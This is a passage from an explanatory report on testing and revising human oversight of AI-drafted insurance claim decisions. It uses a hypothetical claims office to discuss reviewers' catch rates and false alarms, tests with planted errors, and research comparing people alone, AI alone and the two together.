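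Hollnagel notes two further limits in *Safety-II in Practice*. The chapter *RAG* describes the chart as a snapshot, and another chapter with the same short title, *RAG*, warns against assuming that an organisation will realise its potential when the need arises. The claims office would do well to use the grid to choose its drills, then trust the drill results over the ratings. If handlers rate their ability to work by hand at 5 out of 5 but need 20 minutes per claim in a drill, the rating was too high.

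### The cost of slack and the praise of improvisation

Spare capacity is expensive. The 429 minutes that the claims office keeps free each day cost slightly more than one handler's salary, and in most weeks there will be no outage. Woods (2019) treats such capacity as an investment that people have to make before a surprise, but a manager still has to decide how much to invest. The benefit depends on how often bad days occur and how much harm a delay does, and an office that has used its AI system for a year has little data on either.

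Spare time costs less if handlers use it for work they can postpone on a bad day, such as sample checks, training and studying past errors. This only works if they later return to the postponed work. If every week is busy enough to postpone training, the office has lost its slack, although the figures will still show it as available. Sharing capacity between teams, as with the appeals officers, also costs less, provided that both teams aren't overloaded at once. Where a few days' delay does little harm, it may be reasonable for an office to keep less slack and apologise to customers after an outage.

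A more troubling objection is that praising staff for adapting can excuse a bad design. Woods writes that systems succeed because "responsible people adapt to make the system work despite its design". A manager could take this as a reason to leave the design alone. If handlers keep working around the dates, the supplier never has to fix them, and the handlers do unpaid overtime and take the blame when a workaround fails. The better the handlers adapt, the less anyone notices the extra work, because skilled adaptation, as Woods also observes, makes hard work look easy.

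The point of studying how people cope with surprises is to learn where the system is brittle. Woods thinks organisations are mistaken when they call surprises rare or blame them on people who broke the rules. Sometimes people also have to depart from the rules because nobody knows the right ones yet. Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* gives the example of the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when existing guidelines called for an aggressive response to low blood oxygen and hospital staff had to learn how far this applied to a new disease. No designer could have spared them this, but the supplier can fix a misread invoice date.

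The claims office can record every workaround and give someone a deadline to deal with it. If handlers have had to correct the same fault by hand for a month, the head of claims should either have it fixed or include the extra time in the staffing plan.

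## Testing the oversight and revising it after launch

An organisation can give its overseers skill, information, authority and time, and prepare them for when things go wrong, but still not know whether they prevent any harm. To find out, it has to ask three separate questions: whether the oversight exists on paper, whether overseers detect and correct errors, and whether there is less harm than if the AI system or the people worked alone. In the hypothetical claims office, every draft has a named reviewer and the reviewers catch 70% of the wrong drafts, yet the office makes more wrong decisions with review than without it.

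### What documents can prove

Documents are the easiest evidence to collect, so most organisations will probably start with them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation complies with a law such as the EU's AI Act. An auditor can work through a checklist with items about training or a stop button. Or researchers can observe overseers for a set time and record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the outputs they should.

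The checklist is quick, but an auditor can tick every item without learning whether anyone would press the button. The test gives much better evidence, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. That could miss bad cases, because a checklist result can be clear but wrong. Testing wherever a missed error could do serious harm would be safer.

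The template that revealed the unclear responsibilities in the hiring example is more demanding than a checklist. It has fields for the work itself (the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation), for each layer of oversight, and for how overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues intend it for auditors as well as designers. An auditor can turn each entry into a check, as with these five that the invented insurer might write.

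| Field | What the insurer wrote | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | The system confuses invoice dates with damage dates | Compare the entry with last month's errors |
| Signals | Handlers see both dates side by side | Sit with a handler and open ten claims |
| Authority | Any supervisor can switch off drafts of refusals that depend on a date | Ask a supervisor to do it, and time it |
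| Reporting | Handlers report repeated errors to the group that studies patterns | Follow one report from the handler to the change it led to |
| Outcomes | Fewer wrong decisions reach customers | Ask for the figures before and after, and how the office counted |

A completed template proves that somebody has thought about oversight and assigned the tasks, but not that a tired handler will notice a wrong date. Gaube and colleagues warn that having overseers and structures doesn't guarantee less risk. They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but experts from their own group filled it in, so an ordinary office may find it harder to use. The instructions also advise users to concentrate on the processes under their own control, so an insurer and its supplier could each complete a sound template and both leave out how one warns the other.

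### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a signal from noise. When a handler reviews drafts, a hit is changing a wrong draft, a miss is approving a wrong draft, and a false alarm is changing a sound one. The table shows an average day in the claims office. It assumes that changing a wrong draft makes it right and that changing a sound draft makes it wrong.

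| | Handler changes it | Handler approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft | 16.8 (hits) | 7.2 (misses) | 24 |
| Sound draft | 28.8 (false alarms) | 547.2 | 576 |
| Total | 45.6 | 554.4 | 600 |

The handlers catch 70% of the wrong drafts and wrongly change 5% of the sound ones. Only 16.8 of their 45.6 changes (37%) are right, because there are 24 sound drafts for every wrong one. At this catch rate, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if handlers wrongly change fewer than about 2.9% of the sound drafts (16.8 ÷ 576). At the current rates, review could still reduce harm if the errors handlers remove are on average at least 1.7 times as harmful as the ones they add (28.8 ÷ 16.8), so the office should record how serious each error is.

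Handlers can shift this balance without getting any better at recognising errors. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell wrong drafts from sound ones from the readiness to change a draft. The usual measure of ability is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the claims office, d′ is about 2.17. The next table holds d′ at that value and varies only how readily handlers change a draft.

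| Handlers' readiness to change a draft | Wrong drafts caught | Sound drafts wrongly changed | Share of changes that are right | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44% | 1% | 65% | 19 |
| As now | 70% | 5% | 37% | 36 |
| High | 91% | 20% | 16% | 117 |

The most reluctant handlers miss more than half of the wrong drafts, but they are the only ones who do better than the AI system alone, which makes 24 wrong decisions a day. A manager who rewarded handlers for the number of errors they caught would push them towards the bottom row. The formula assumes that handlers' suspicion of sound drafts and of wrong drafts follows two bell curves of equal width. Real handlers will fit this only roughly, so the office has to measure both rates rather than calculate one from the other.

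The override rate, the share of drafts that people change, is a poor measure of oversight, though managers may prefer it because the software records it automatically. The next table compares two invented offices, each with 600 drafts a day.

| | Good system, attentive review | Weaker system, inattentive review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 6 | 24 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 4.2 (70%) | 4.8 (20%) |
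| Sound drafts wrongly changed | 5.9 (1%) | 5.8 (1%) |
| Override rate | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Wrong drafts missed | 1.8 | 19.2 |

The two override rates are almost the same, but one office misses more than ten times as many errors as the other. To tell which kind of office it has, an insurer must find out how many approved drafts were wrong. It could recheck a random sample, but that is slow. In the original claims office, a checker would have to recheck 77 approved drafts on average to find one missed error. To collect 81 wrong drafts from the normal flow, handlers would have to judge about 2,025 drafts, which at 12 minutes each would take all 12 handlers more than five days.

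### Tests with planted errors

A cheaper method is to mix drafts containing known errors with the others and count how many the handlers catch. *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study of people who worked with a programming agent, used planted defects this way. It gave each participant two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one result had no defect, one had an obvious defect and one had a silent defect, in random order. The study separates perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found the defect and dealt with it).

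Neither of the first two can replace the third, though an office will be tempted to measure them because a staff survey or a log of opened documents is easier. In one experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new interface made people more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy. A handler can also open an invoice without reading the date.

The number of planted errors needed depends on how precise the answer has to be:

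number of planted errors = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

In this formula, p is the expected catch rate and m is the margin of error. The factor 1.96 means that about 95 out of 100 such tests would come within the margin of the true rate. Estimating a 70% catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 planted errors, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 323. The formula assumes that each error is an independent trial, but handlers differ and some errors resemble each other, so the office will need somewhat more planted errors.

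With 81 planted errors, each handler would get about seven. A handler who catches 70% of errors on average would find four or fewer of the seven more than a third of the time. The results can therefore help in judging the office as a whole, but they are very little help in judging any one handler.

A test also has to resemble normal work. If the insurer planted 81 errors in one day, wrong drafts would be more than four times as common as usual, and handlers would notice. If it plants four a day, the smaller test takes about 20 working days and the larger one about 81. The supplier may have changed the model before the larger test ends.

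The mix of errors in the test also affects the measured catch rate. Suppose handlers catch 90% of wrong valuations but only 40% of misread dates. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 65%. If 80% of the system's real errors are misread dates, the true rate is 50%. The insurer should test with copies of errors the system has really made, in roughly their real proportions. These should include overpayments found in the sample checks, because customers don't appeal against overpayments.

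*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing judgement in science. Testers first establish the right answer independently, then keep a verified copy and introduce exactly one known error. They then compare the results under neutral instructions with the results when they explicitly ask for an audit. This comparison could help explain a low catch rate in the claims office. If handlers find 50% of planted errors in normal work and 90% when a supervisor asks them to look for one, they can see the errors but aren't normally searching for them. If they find 50% either way, the screen probably doesn't show the information they need. The protocol comes from an organic chemistry task and would need testing on other kinds of work.

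Handlers should know that a test is under way, since secret tests could destroy the trust that makes people report their own mistakes. The insurer could announce that planted errors will appear over the coming months and agree with the handlers or their works council to report results only for the whole office. It could also show each handler privately what they missed. People who know about a test will probably check more carefully, so the measured catch rate may be too high. Planting a few errors all year round should reduce this effect, because people are unlikely to stay extra careful for that long.

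No planted error may reach a customer. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on AI tools for messages between patients and clinics, recommends a separate test environment that can't endanger patients or disturb the live records. This is the safest choice, but people in a test environment know that nothing is at stake, so the insurer could instead test handlers in their normal queue. It could use copies of closed claims with changed names, and have the mail and payment systems block these copies whatever the handler clicks. Someone should check that the block works before the first error goes in. If a handler wants to phone the roofer about a planted claim, the screen should reveal the test. One named person should account for every planted claim at the end of the day, and keep them out of the office's statistics and the supplier's training data.

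### Comparing oversight with its alternatives

A high catch rate doesn't show that review is worthwhile, because it leaves out false alarms. The most direct way to test this is to compare the results of review with those of the AI system alone. The two differ only on the drafts that handlers change, so the insurer doesn't need to judge all 600 claims. An expert can judge which version of each changed draft is right, without knowing which one came from the handler. If right changes outnumber wrong ones, review reduces the number of wrong decisions.

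Judging a week's 228 changes at 12 minutes each takes 2,736 minutes, a little over half a day's work for the whole office. If 37% of the changes are right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so one week is enough to show that review adds errors. If 48% are right, the office would need more than a week of changes to draw a conclusion.

The office can compare the AI system with people alone by using the 36 claims a day that handlers decide with the draft hidden. An expert needs to judge only the claims on which the handler and the draft disagree. After a month, the comparison will cover about 720 claims.

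Suppose people working alone get 8% of claims wrong, or 48 a day. The office makes 36 wrong decisions a day with AI and human review, but the AI system without review makes only 24. A manager who compared the new arrangement only with the old one would call it a success and miss that the reviewers were making the results worse.

### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with an uncertainty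 range from −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference in accuracy.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
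| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would be a problem for oversight, because organisations often bring in AI for tasks it does better than their staff. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, as the claims handlers do. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average result of those three was positive, but far too uncertain to rely on.

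Most of that research predates today's generative AI, but newer evidence doesn't suggest that the problem is disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave some reason to think it was, since the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, combinations again did worse than whichever was better, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, range −0.52 to −0.18).

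In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI came closer to the better of the two alone, or surpassed it, when they handled different parts of the work. This fits the argument for dividing tasks deliberately, but the researchers didn't assign studies to these arrangements, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so some of the figures may contain unnoticed errors.

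An insurer can't predict its own results from these averages, because results vary enormously between experiments. A reviewer who prevents one disaster a year would also hardly affect an average. Participants in the experiments may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis with this in mind. People who never hear whether they were right can't easily learn when to overrule a machine, so results could be better in an office that gives its overseers regular feedback.

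Professional skill doesn't guarantee a good result either. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI, but the AI also determined how many people read each image.

### What is known from workplaces

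There is much less evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

AI-drafted replies to patients are a good example, because many clinics already use them and the clinician's job is very close to that of the claims handler. In 2025 Biro and colleagues ran a simulation in which doctors reviewed such drafts, some of which contained errors. In a simulation, researchers know exactly which drafts are wrong. In a live inbox they usually don't, and studies there have tended to measure time and use instead:

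- In a pilot by Garcia and colleagues with 162 clinicians, summarised by Physician's Weekly, clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. The time they took to reply did not change.
- Researchers at New York University found that clinicians replied about 7% faster with drafts, or about 20 seconds per message. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* adds that the work of reviewing and editing might offset this gain.
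- A newer study, which Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a large rural health system. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would need to write the reply.

The 20% figure is as ambiguous as an override rate. Clinicians may not have used the other drafts because they were careful, because the drafts were poor, or because they never looked at them. The time savings are also ambiguous, since clinicians save the most time by sending drafts unread. The Dartmouth study, the largest of the three, evaluated the drafts but not the people checking them. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong replies its clinicians send will probably have to run its own test.

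### Why a test result expires

A test covers one version of the AI system, one group of overseers and one mix of cases. In 2025 Ang and colleagues criticised older sociotechnical principles for assuming that technology is stable. This is only partly fair to Cherns, who insisted that design is never finished. But a claims handler can't count on an AI system working the same way next month, as the miners and clerks in the classic studies could with their machines.

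Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, compared eight sociotechnical rules of thumb with principles from 18 publications on AI. He concluded that continuous evolution is a basic characteristic of sociotechnical systems. When people jointly use their freedom to intervene, they come to adapt and redesign the system. For example, a handler's repeated corrections to dates can provide evidence for a new claim form. Herrmann based this conclusion on guidelines and did not follow workplaces over time. He and his colleagues had previously checked the eight rules against 306 problems from 13 cases, only one of which involved AI.

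At least four things can make the claims office's test results out of date.

When the supplier releases a new model version, the system may improve while the oversight gets worse, because the remaining errors may be subtler and harder for handlers to catch. The insurer can check the drafts by running old claims through the new version, but it also has to retest the handlers to find out whether they catch a smaller share of the errors.

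The claims can change while the model stays the same, for example when repair prices rise or a new kind of roof tile becomes popular. The office can detect this data drift by counting the claims that the date comparison stops. If it normally stops 60 of 600 claims a day, chance alone will rarely push the number above 82 (three standard deviations above the average), so a higher count can serve as an alarm. A slow rise from 60 to 66 would seldom trigger that alarm but would stand out in a monthly average, so the office should check both the daily counts and the monthly average.

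Handlers may have found a faster workaround on the screen that skips the original documents. The procedure and the template will still describe the old way of working, so to notice this, somebody has to sit with the handlers again, as the analysts did before launch.

Three years after launch, half of the claims handlers may never have decided claims without AI. An office that tested its oversight with handlers who used to decide claims manually knows little about how well these newer handlers oversee the AI.

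Langer and colleagues do not say how often an organisation should retest, or whether every update or change of staff requires a new test. A full test after every small update would be too expensive. The insurer could plant a few errors continuously and run a larger test when the results change or the supplier announces a new model.

### When to reopen the division of tasks

Small corrections, such as a clearer screen or a new rule about dates, can go ahead whenever somebody sees the need. Some events should make the insurer review who does what. People at the insurer should agree in advance which events those are, because managers can usually find a reason to delay the review once a system is running.

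| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model or adds a new function | Which claims the system may draft or settle |
| The error rate or the mix of claims moves outside its usual range | The limits within which the system may operate |
| The office takes on a new kind of claim, or the law changes | Whether people should decide these claims until there is evidence |
| The catch rate in planted tests falls below an agreed minimum | What handlers see, how much time they have, and whether they should judge first |
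| Wrong changes outnumber right ones over a month | Whether handlers should review every draft |
| A workaround has lasted for more than a month | Whether the task belongs with the people who now do it |
| Experienced handlers leave, or trainees can't decide claims unaided | Which claims to keep away from the AI system |
| A wrong decision causes serious harm | The whole arrangement for that kind of claim |

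The handlers should take part in each review, as they did in the original analysis, because they can often explain why a figure has changed. Herrmann prefers temporary interventions to a complete stop, because a stop can be risky if not everyone involved knows about it. The insurer can likewise make a redesign temporary by trying it on a fifth of the claims for two weeks and setting a date to return to the old arrangement unless the results are better.

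Managers will probably find it hardest to act on evidence that human review adds nothing, because removing a check looks reckless. They should first make sure the evidence is good enough, since a small test can miss a real benefit and the errors that handlers remove may be more serious than the ones they add. The office can also try to repair the review, for instance by letting handlers change a draft only when they can point to the document that contradicts it. That should reduce mistaken changes more than correct ones.

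If the repaired review still causes more harm than it prevents, the insurer should stop reviewing every draft. Continuing would give managers and customers the false sense of security that Green warned about in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Stopping would also give handlers time to decide refusals and unusual claims themselves and to check samples of the rest. If the system is too unreliable to handle the remaining claims without a review of every draft, the insurer shouldn't use it for them.
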